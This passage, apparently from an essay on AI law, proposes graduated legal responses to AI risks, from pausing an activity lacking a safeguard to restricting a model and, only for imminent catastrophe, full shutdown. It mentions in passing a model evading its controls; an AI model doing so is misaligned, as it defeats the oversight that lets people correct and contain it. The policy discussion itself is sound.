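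AI law could use a similar scale. A missing safeguard would justify briefly pausing the activity it protects, a credible sign that a model had evaded its controls would justify restricting that model, and only an imminent catastrophe would justify a complete shutdown. The developer in the example would have to stop its hacking tests until the separate team had checked the network, but its customers could keep using the released model.
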